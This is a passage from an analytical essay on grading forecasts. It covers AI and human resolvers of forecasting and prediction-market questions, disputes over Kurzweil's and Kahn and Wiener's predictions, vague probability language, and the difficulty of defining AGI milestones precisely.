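The Gemini agents would have annulled no questions on their own. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker, which was used only on questions where the Gemini agents disagreed. If three agents agreed on an answer to an unanswerable question, nothing in the system would catch the mistake. At a rate of 3.9%, nearly 60 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, so the system probably gave a yes or no to more than 50 that had no proper answer.

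The same agents tended to accept the short extracts in search results without opening the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Someone looking at the page in January can't tell when a grant appeared there. Gemini 3 Pro saw a "last updated" date inside the period and resolved the question anyway. Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates, depending on its instructions.

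Hindsight helps a grader only if the outcome is recorded where the grader can find it. Another question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular executive orders. The answer was in a public database, but most AI agents have trouble with search forms and pages that load only after a click. The Gemini agents got it wrong. FutureSearch warns that for obscure bureaucratic events like this, finding nothing in a search is not strong evidence that nothing happened.

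Even a few wrong answers affect the forecasters' scores. Suppose the grader records a share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes the wrong way round. A forecaster who always gives probability $c$ to the true answer then has an expected Brier score of

$$(1-c)^2 + \varepsilon(2c-1)$$

If 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who gives 90% to the truth scores 0.026 instead of 0.010, and one who gives 70% scores 0.098 instead of 0.090. The better forecaster's score worsens more, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.008, almost as much as the gain from breaking questions into smaller ones. These errors matter more as tests detect smaller differences between forecasters. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a later FutureSearch set of 1,417 questions that can detect a difference of 0.004.

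### Automated grading with money at stake

People who run prediction markets have a strong reason to want cheap and reliable grading, because traders win or lose money on every answer. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A system called UMA settles many of these contracts. Anyone can propose an answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it, and disputes go to a vote.

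*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports that the answers people give to UMA are right 98.2% of the time. UMA's experimental AI resolver, the Truth Bot, was right only 75% of the time, in good part because it answered some questions before their deadlines, which meant forecasting the outcome without the information available later. On sports results and asset prices, where the answer is usually a published number or score, the bot was right 99.3% of the time.

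*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a higher overall figure for the bot, about 90%, at half a cent per question. It also cites a Chainlink Labs test in which an AI resolver was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. That resolver used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current models may do better. The difference between subjects is still informative, because an election dispute or a company's announcement leaves more to interpret than a final score.

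The hardest predictions to check are those that traders dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied disputed Polymarket events with about $972 million in trading. Once a dispute had begun, language models with web access agreed with UMA's final ruling about 90% of the time. This doesn't prove the models were right that often, since UMA's voters can be wrong too. Given only an event's rules, the models couldn't reliably predict whether people would later dispute it. This casts some doubt on how well any automated check can detect ambiguity before the outcome is known.

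### Forecasts that are too long to mark

These systems all grade short answers. People also write forecasts as essays that explain what will cause a change and what will follow from it. Chandak and colleagues left such forecasts out of their study because it is "unclear how to grade these". Nearly a year later, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* still used only multiple-choice questions in its main comparison.

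*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tries to cover both kinds. Models predict when scientific results will appear, and grading these predictions requires only the publication date, because a prediction that is $d$ months off earns $e^{-0.1d}$ points (0.55 for six months, 0.30 for a year). The models also write proposals for solving open research problems. Another language model with web access grades the proposals from 0 to 10 using written criteria. These grades measure whether a proposal is scientifically plausible, and a plausible proposal may still fail.

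It is also unclear how far to trust a language model's judgment of a long text. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that most tests of AI judges have used short texts, whereas judging a long one means assessing coverage, organisation and consistency across the whole document. A language model can produce grades for loosely worded text, as one did when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it to mark decade-old forum comments, but it first has to identify what each comment predicted.

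Researchers therefore tend to test forecasters on the questions that are easiest to grade, which can change who appears to be ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) makes this complaint about a leaderboard that people were citing as evidence that AI had caught up with the best human forecasters. The leaderboard used only questions based on historical data series, which can be graded quickly from established databases. On questions from prediction markets, the human forecasters were still ahead in April 2026, with a score of 80.3 to the best AI's 75.8 (higher is better). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its point about the choice of questions is sound.

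Sometimes nobody grades the forecasts. Many organisations publish lists of research topics they expect to grow. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reports a search of public sources that found no commercial provider or public programme publishing a verdict on its own past lists. A verdict takes years, and in the meantime people can easily remember the successes and forget the rest. Successes also mean little without a baseline, because if most topics grew, anyone could have picked some that did.

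The paper's remedy is for forecasters to fix the length of the list and write down three possible outcomes before anyone knows which will occur. They then publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the list. The paper includes six bets made this way, with their fingerprints timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain. Nobody can then rewrite the forecasts unnoticed, but readers still have to wait for the results.

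## How vague wording lets one prediction receive opposite grades

Forecasters who seal a list of predictions can't rewrite it later, but people can still disagree about what the predictions meant. Even graders who agree on what happened may give the same prediction opposite grades. Several people have graded the predictions of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and their results differ widely.

### Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

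Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 of the book's predictions. He marked 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Together they make up 86% of the predictions he graded. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis later repeated this figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the list as it stood when the article came out and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate.

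Luu and Kurzweil graded different lists, so wording can't explain the whole gap. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong reported a fairer comparison. He split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, chose which statements to grade and covered 171 of them.

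| Who graded | True or nearly | Undecided or partly correct | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Predictions that came true late explain little of the difference. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years by counting anything that was true by 2011. Kurzweil's own figure was still 78% without the 12 late predictions.

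Kurzweil interpreted his predictions generously when he graded them. He marked his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets or on their belts, and he gave a jacket with 18 pockets as an example. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and added that many devices contain more than one computer. He argued that his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye required only that some exist, since he had never said they would be common.

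Armstrong had told his volunteers to read more strictly and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt. He asked them to consider how someone in 1999 would have imagined a future in which people "routinely" used mobile phones.

The graders also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the book in January 2010 and 147 by October, while Armstrong counted 172. The counting method can change the score even if graders agree on every claim. Suppose a book has 20 passages with four linked claims each. All four claims come true in ten passages, and all four fail in the other ten. Counting every claim gives 40 right out of 80, or 50%. A grader who counts each correct claim separately but treats each failed passage as one mistake gets 40 right out of 50, or 80%. One reader of Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil might be counting this way.

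Splitting a passage into separate predictions can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, but complained that the second was only trivially true.

Graders can also disagree about partly correct predictions. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong picked ten predictions at random and judged five of them at least weakly true. A reader who graded the same ten put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, and Armstrong replied that he had thought his own grading was too harsh. Their grades differed mainly because Armstrong gave some credit when most of a prediction was sound, while the reader required every part to be right.

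Other futurists may grade themselves as Kurzweil does. One of them, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, called Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound" and reported similar grades for a set of forecasts from the 1990s, with 66% correct and 22% essentially correct. The difference between "correct" and "essentially correct" is easy to miss. According to AI for Good, a United Nations platform, Kurzweil later said that 86% of his predictions "were correct to the year", but that figure includes the 12 he had marked as late.

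### Disagreeing about facts and about meaning

Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, which he split into 105 statements. This time 34 people returned grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. Together they made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported the shares in the last column.

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
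| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil did worse over the longer period, though the table may exaggerate the decline. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the graders that a statement had to be true in 2019 itself. He also told them to follow their intuition where the words were ambiguous, so their grades reflect how they interpreted the wording as well as what they knew.

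Armstrong measured disagreement over each statement by the standard deviation of its grades, roughly how far a typical grade lies from the average. It is 0 if all the graders agree, 1.4 if their grades are spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The standard deviation averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements.

Everyone agreed on five statements, grading each one "false". One of these was that an artificial environment of touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". The vagueness of "widely" made no difference because nobody had built a fully convincing one. As Muehlhauser points out, graders can still settle an imprecise forecast when every reasonable reading gives the same answer.

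The graders disagreed most about whether computing was so common that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue" (a spread of 1.7). The spread would be that wide if, for example, 36% answered "true", 36% answered "false" and the rest couldn't decide. The claim that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks had the next widest spread, at 1.6.

The dispute over hard disks was probably about meaning. Anyone could check that companies still sold them in 2019, so the statement was false if "fully" was taken literally. Graders who accepted it may have been thinking of phones and new laptops. The statement about students leaves room for disagreement about both facts and meaning. A survey could measure how many students lacked a computer, but people would still have to decide how few counts as "rarely".

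Sources can disagree about the facts even when a forecast is clearly worded. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Kurzweil's claim that three-dimensional computer chips were "commonly used" by 2009 also led to a largely factual dispute. He said that many if not most new chips were three-dimensional. The science journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), replied that they were a niche product. He cited a forecast from a market survey that they would make up about a quarter of the memory chip market by 2015 and only 6% of the market for other chips. Agreed sales figures would have settled most of this argument, though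 the two men could still have disagreed about what "commonly" meant.

A researcher could separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving all the graders the same facts and asking them to grade again. Any disagreement that disappeared would have been about facts, and most of what remained would be about meaning. A reader of Armstrong's results similarly proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's arguments to see how many grades changed. But those arguments mix facts with favourable readings, so a neutral fact sheet would make a better test.

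Another reader suggested giving some graders a prediction and others its opposite. Suppose 70% of one group agree that a technology is ubiquitous and 60% of the other agree that it isn't. The figures add up to more than 100%, so either the wording is vague enough to allow both answers or people tend to agree with whatever they are shown.

### Eight experts and a hundred innovations

Experts have the same difficulty. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how the eight experts used a five-point scale:

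1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The rate was about 80% in computing and communications and no higher than 50% in any other field. Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 45% is a good result.

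This scale mixes whether something happened with how impressive it was to predict it, so the average can mislead. If seven experts say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is 2 and the forecast passes. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked categories like these isn't strictly valid, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

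The experts differed greatly over how many of the innovations had happened. They agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which a new exercise video might satisfy.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is also hard to interpret. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, which would be extreme overconfidence, since only about 45 did. Or they may have meant that 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood of happening, perhaps 65% to 90%. They would then have expected roughly 59 to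 86 of those to succeed, and their overconfidence could have been much milder.

Muehlhauser favours the harsher interpretation because Kahn and Wiener followed their main list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list more than 83%. This is good evidence that they were highly confident, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because 90 innovations with an 83% chance each would produce only 75 successes. On either interpretation, they expected far more than 45 successes.

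A determined defender could deny that they had forecast anything, because the book says it isn't an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and an opinion that "can be found" might be someone else's. Muehlhauser thinks the disclaimer applied to the book's broad scenarios and that the technology list was meant as a set of predictions.

### How one word moves the date

Vague wording can also make it unclear when a forecast came true. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If the early internet and similar networks count as such a facility, the grade depends on how many people need access for it to count as "wide."

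| People with access | Reached by about | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | The 1970s | Correct |
| Millions | The late 1980s | Correct |
| A billion | 2005 | Too early |

IEEE Spectrum reports that France's Minitel network, which let people look up phone numbers and buy train tickets from home, had almost three million terminals in 1987. The World Bank estimates that about 2 million people had internet access in 1990 and 124 million in 2000. A strict grader could still reject the forecast because the internet stores its data on many separate computers and has no central facility.

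How far the date moves depends on the speed of progress. If a quantity doubles every $d$ years, then requiring $k$ times as much of it delays fulfilment by

$$d \log_2 k$$

years. The number of internet users grew 62-fold during the 1990s, which means that it doubled about every 1.7 years. At that rate, two graders whose ideas of "wide" differ by a factor of ten will disagree about the date by between five and six years.

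When progress is slow, a small difference in how graders define a word can shift the date a prediction comes true by years. A 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. Suppose that forecasters got 80% of next-day rain predictions right in 1972 and improved by half a percentage point a year. A grader who counts 85% as reliable will say the prediction came true in 1982, within the period, while one who requires 90% will say it came true in 1992, four years too late. The 1964 forecasters also expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and forecasts of advanced AI still depend heavily on how such terms are defined.

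### What "likely" means

Forecasters can be vague about their confidence as well as about the event. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about a 65% chance. When he asked members of the office's board, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin quoted in the blog post *How likely is "likely"?* (2018).

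No attack came. If "serious possibility" meant 20%, the forecast's Brier score was 0.04, which is very good. If it meant 65%, the score was 0.42, and if it meant 80%, the score was 0.64. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The analysts' score therefore depends on which of their colleagues converts the phrase into a number.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent argued that analysts should use a few expressions with fixed meanings. For example, "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points. In a survey Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, people generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but often disagreed about other expressions.

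However, a study of 58 years of American intelligence estimates found that analysts' choice of words varied widely from decade to decade (Kesselman, 2008). The most common choice by far was "will", which appeared more than 700 times and, taken literally, expresses complete certainty. Most of the 1964 technology forecasts also used "will".

Official definitions of "likely" also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for a chance of at least 66%, while the standard for American intelligence agencies is 55% to 80%. An event with a 60% chance is therefore likely only under the intelligence standard. Ordinary readers vary even more. When the Mauboussins surveyed the public, most people put a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and 80%, a range similar to the one Kent's colleagues gave for "serious possibility" in 1951.

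Paul Lehner and colleagues proposed a way to score vaguely worded forecasts in 2012. Readers study the text and estimate what probability its author would have given to a precisely worded event. The researchers combine these estimates and score the combined probability as if the author had stated it. This lets them compare prose forecasts with numerical ones. Muehlhauser wants the method tested more extensively before he relies on it.

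The weakness is that the readers may be wrong about what the author believed. Imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "likely" only for events with a 65% chance. If readers infer 80%, the forecaster will look overconfident. The expected Brier score rises from 0.2275 to

$$0.2275 + (0.80-0.65)^2 = 0.25$$

which is no better than saying 50% every time. Averaging over more readers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Researchers could test the method by asking forecasters to record their probabilities privately before writing the prose, then comparing those numbers with the readers' guesses.

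### What forecasters gain from vagueness

A vague forecast can sound bold when it is made but be graded as a weaker claim. For example, a forecaster might predict that a device will be "common" in ten years when there is a 90% chance that shops will sell it, a 50% chance that a tenth of households will own one and a 15% chance that most will. The audience may think "common" means that most households will own one, which would be impressive to foresee. Ten years later, the forecaster can claim success if shops sell the device. One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil used "common" in much this way, for anything commercially available.

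A reading loose enough to make a prediction correct can also make it worthless. Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming so small that they would be embedded in clothing and the environment. This was wrong if taken literally, though it looks right if taken to mean that smartphones and other small devices would do the work of computers. But as Rennie pointed out, BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002, so by that standard computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke.

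Rennie found that Kurzweil had hedged even more when writing about a class of cancer drugs. In the main discussion of his 1999 book, Kurzweil suggested only that the drugs would help to reduce cancer. In an imaginary conversation elsewhere, a character from the future tells him that such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that. He could have taken credit if the drugs had succeeded, and pointed to this reply if they failed.

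Hindsight may have affected Kurzweil's grading, or he may have meant something different from what readers understood, so none of this proves that he was dishonest. But generous grading doesn't serve his own reason for making predictions. Kurzweil writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he studies trends to time his projects. An inventor who in 1999 planned a product around widespread speech translation by 2009 would have mistimed it, even though Kurzweil graded the prediction "essentially correct".

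### When to leave a forecast vague

Turning a rough expectation into a precise forecast takes skill and time, and the precise version may leave out what mattered. Someone in 1964 could have replaced "wide access" with "a million registered users of one central computer". That forecast would have been easy to grade but would have missed the web. Muehlhauser says that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are often impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much work. Colleagues can still learn from a vague forecast what its author expects, even if nobody can score it.

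A forecaster can make both kinds of forecast. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and the two men negotiated detailed rules for deciding the winner. Kurzweil later made a film in which the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because he thinks Kapor is implying that a computer will take centuries to pass, if one ever does. Both claims are reasonable, and a grader can mark the date wrong and the general direction right.

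Another solution is to choose a judge in advance. The forecaster writes down the vague forecast, explains what it is meant to cover, and gives a probability that the judge will later call it true. Muehlhauser mentions this approach but warns that it can be prohibitively expensive. It also requires the forecaster to predict how the judge will read the words. If the event has an 80% chance on a loose reading and a 30% chance on a strict one, and the judge is equally likely to choose either, the forecaster should say

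$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$$

The wording is still vague, but the forecaster can no longer choose the reading after seeing the outcome.

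## Why AI milestones are hard to write down precisely

Most people who write questions about AI try to word them precisely so that the answer doesn't depend on a judge's interpretation. Decision analysts, notably Ronald Howard of Stanford, check wording with the clairvoyance test. The writer imagines a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but refuses to interpret anything. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what the writer meant.

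A clairvoyant who knew every future test score and every job that machines had taken over would still need to ask which abilities count before answering "Will AI be as intelligent as a person by 2030?" Defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches humans at most tasks doesn't help much. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people can still argue over which tasks count and which humans set the standard. The clairvoyant would need much less clarification to answer "Will an AI system score at least 600 on the mathematics section of the 2016 SAT, the American college entrance exam?"

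Even careful wording can fail in unusual circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a prediction market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, which included being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". It is unclear whether that would cover missing a key meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. AI questions are especially prone to unforeseen cases like this because they often describe machines that nobody has built yet.

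### What precision leaves out

The SAT question is easy to settle, but few people care about the SAT itself. They want to know whether machines can reason or do people's jobs, and they use the score as a stand-in.

In 2023 Jessica Taylor made a prediction about a word puzzle that asked for a 20-word sequence with exact numbers of repeated words. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, she wouldn't have been surprised if AI solved that exact prompt by 2025, but she thought something nearby and easy for humans would probably remain unsolved. Anyone can check whether AI solves the exact prompt by typing it in. "Something nearby" is closer to what she wanted to know, but it covers many prompts, and even someone who could see the future would have to ask how near and how easy they must be. Taylor later marked the prediction false and said she had underestimated progress.

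Precisely specified tasks also tend to be easier for AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger scores ten AI predictions made that January. The blogger had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. One likely reason is that developers can train a system on anything they can score automatically. AI may therefore reach a precise milestone well before it has the broad ability that the milestone stands for.

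The mismatch can be written as a formula. Let $X$ be the event people care about and $Q$ the event the question describes. Then

$$P(Q) = P(X)\,P(Q \mid X) + P(\text{not } X)\,P(Q \mid \text{not } X)$$

Suppose $X is the milestone a question is meant to track, and $Q$ is the event that the question's written criteria are met. In a good question, $P(Q \mid X)$ is close to 1 and $P(Q \mid \text{not } X)$ is close to 0. A writer can guarantee both by using $X$ itself as the criterion, but if $X$ is "real general intelligence", nobody can then settle the question.

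### A contest that no longer runs

The best-known attempt to define AGI precisely is on Metaculus. In January 2020 a user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
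- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game, after less than 100 hours of play.

The SAT criterion no longer distinguishes between leading AI systems. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder exam than the SAT.

The Loebner criterion has a different problem, because the contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "ambiguous" in March 2025. On another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. As of December 2024, that question had closed but had not been resolved. Metaculus administrators noted that judges in past contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions,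 and interpreted the criterion as a tough test run by reasonably well-informed judges. This interpretation clarifies the wording, but someone still has to organise such a test.

In early 2020, forecasters estimated that the "weakly general" milestone would be reached in 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that their estimate later came forward to January 2026. By October 2025 the question was still open, and the estimate had moved back almost two years, to 17 October 2027, while AI improved rapidly. Some of that delay may reflect doubts about whether anyone would run the tests, since the question requires a system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

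Somebody could meet most of the criteria by training an ordinary language model specifically on the exam, the schemas and the game, without building anything very general. A much more capable system could also not be counted because nobody had tested it on an old Atari game.

Metaculus has a tougher AGI question whose criteria include a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning. On Manifold, a site where people mostly trade with play money, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that meets those criteria will fall short of AGI. A handful of traders put the chance at 76%. The market will resolve "no" if its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so it relies on one person's opinion instead of narrow criteria.

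### Questions that depend on somebody else's decision

A question writer can rely on an organisation's own classification instead of designing a test, but the organisation may change that classification. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models' risk in four areas, including persuasion. A survey by the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 40%, according to the research group Epoch AI. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the organisers had to void the question.

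A clairvoyant could have answered this question in any future where OpenAI kept the category. But the 40% was a forecast of OpenAI's rating, which depended on the company's tests and thresholds as well as on how persuasive its models became, so the models could have become far more persuasive without changing the answer.

The writers could have added that the question would resolve "no" if OpenAI dropped the category. A forecast of 40% would then have earned a Brier score of 0.16, but that score would have depended on an administrative change rather than on anything about persuasion. They could instead have asked a panel to apply the old definition, but the resolution would then have depended on someone's judgment again.

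Some writers name a judge when they write the question. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, people with accurate records in earlier tournaments. Participants were asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

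Naming Bostrom removes most of the argument about what AGI means, but it makes the forecasts harder to interpret. Someone might think AGI has a 20% chance of existing by 2030, and that Bostrom would affirm it with a 40% chance if it did and a 1% chance if it didn't. That person should say

$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.01 \approx 0.09$$

Someone who gives AGI only a 9% chance but is sure that Bostrom would recognise and announce it should also give a 9% chance that he announces it. Bostrom could also adopt a stricter definition or not comment. If Bostrom said that a system was "arguably" AGI, even a clairvoyant might hesitate over how to resolve the question.

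In another market, the person who had made the prediction also decided whether it had come true. Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* took its claim from Rob Toews's list of AI predictions for 2025 in Forbes. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's end-of-year verdict even if others disagreed. The market resolved "no". This rule made the market easy to settle, but it meant that traders were forecasting what Toews would write.

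### When people dispute the result

A January prediction, later scored in Planned Obsolescence, gave AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of 2026. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and the author announced on X that the prediction had already come true. Several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. The author, who had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, eventually called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". If it counts as fulfilled, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64. If the objectors are right and nothing changes by December, the score will be 0.04.

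The same post reviews its author's forecast of an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. The author asked two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help grade it. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. The author leaned towards Sol's answer but called the result unclear. A clairvoyant would know about an undocumented party but a grader wouldn't, so a question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to grade.

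Traders may argue over the rules while holding bets that depend on them. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders discussed draft rules for a Turing test to decide the outcome. One trader preferred not to have such a test. They had bet because they thought it was a poor criterion, and they assumed the market would resolve "yes" only if AGI became obvious to ordinary people.

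When real money is at stake, a platform needs someone to make the final decision. At Kalshi, as Astral Codex Ten explains, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria. On Polymarket, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote to settle disputes. A Wall Street Journal analysis, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. These figures cover disputes on all subjects, but a dispute over a loosely worded AI market would go through the same vote.

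### One survey, two dates

Definitions also affect the dates that experts give. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers. The median year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor."

Both survey questions told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Unaided machines had to outperform human workers at lower cost, and respondents were to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement would explain a long delay, since businesses can take decades to adopt a technology, but it was not part of either survey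 question.

The main difference is that HLMI refers to every task and full automation to every occupation. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. The researchers' median forecast for full automation was 69 years later than for HLMI. Some may have thought that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, because someone also has to decide what needs doing, for example.

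The surrounding questions differed too. Respondents estimated dates for several specific occupations before answering the question about full automation, which may have reminded them of jobs that would be hard to automate. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Nobody knows how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Neither definition fully passes the clairvoyance test. Epoch AI describes HLMI as "seemingly including robotics", and a clairvoyant would also have to ask whether one obscure task that machines still did badly would delay it.

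The 69-year gap is larger than the change in researchers' opinions since the previous year's survey, when the medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. Sarma and colleagues report that asking the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Metaculus forecasters' dates also depended on the definition. In October 2025, they expected "weakly general" AI in 2027 and AI that met a tougher definition in 2033.

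### Did AI solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By the start of 2026 it had recognised a solution to only one. The question "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026?" is hard to settle, even though the list is short and computers can check proofs. By early December AI had produced at least two results that might count.

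On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with Anthropic's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his understanding of some of the mathematics. The organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

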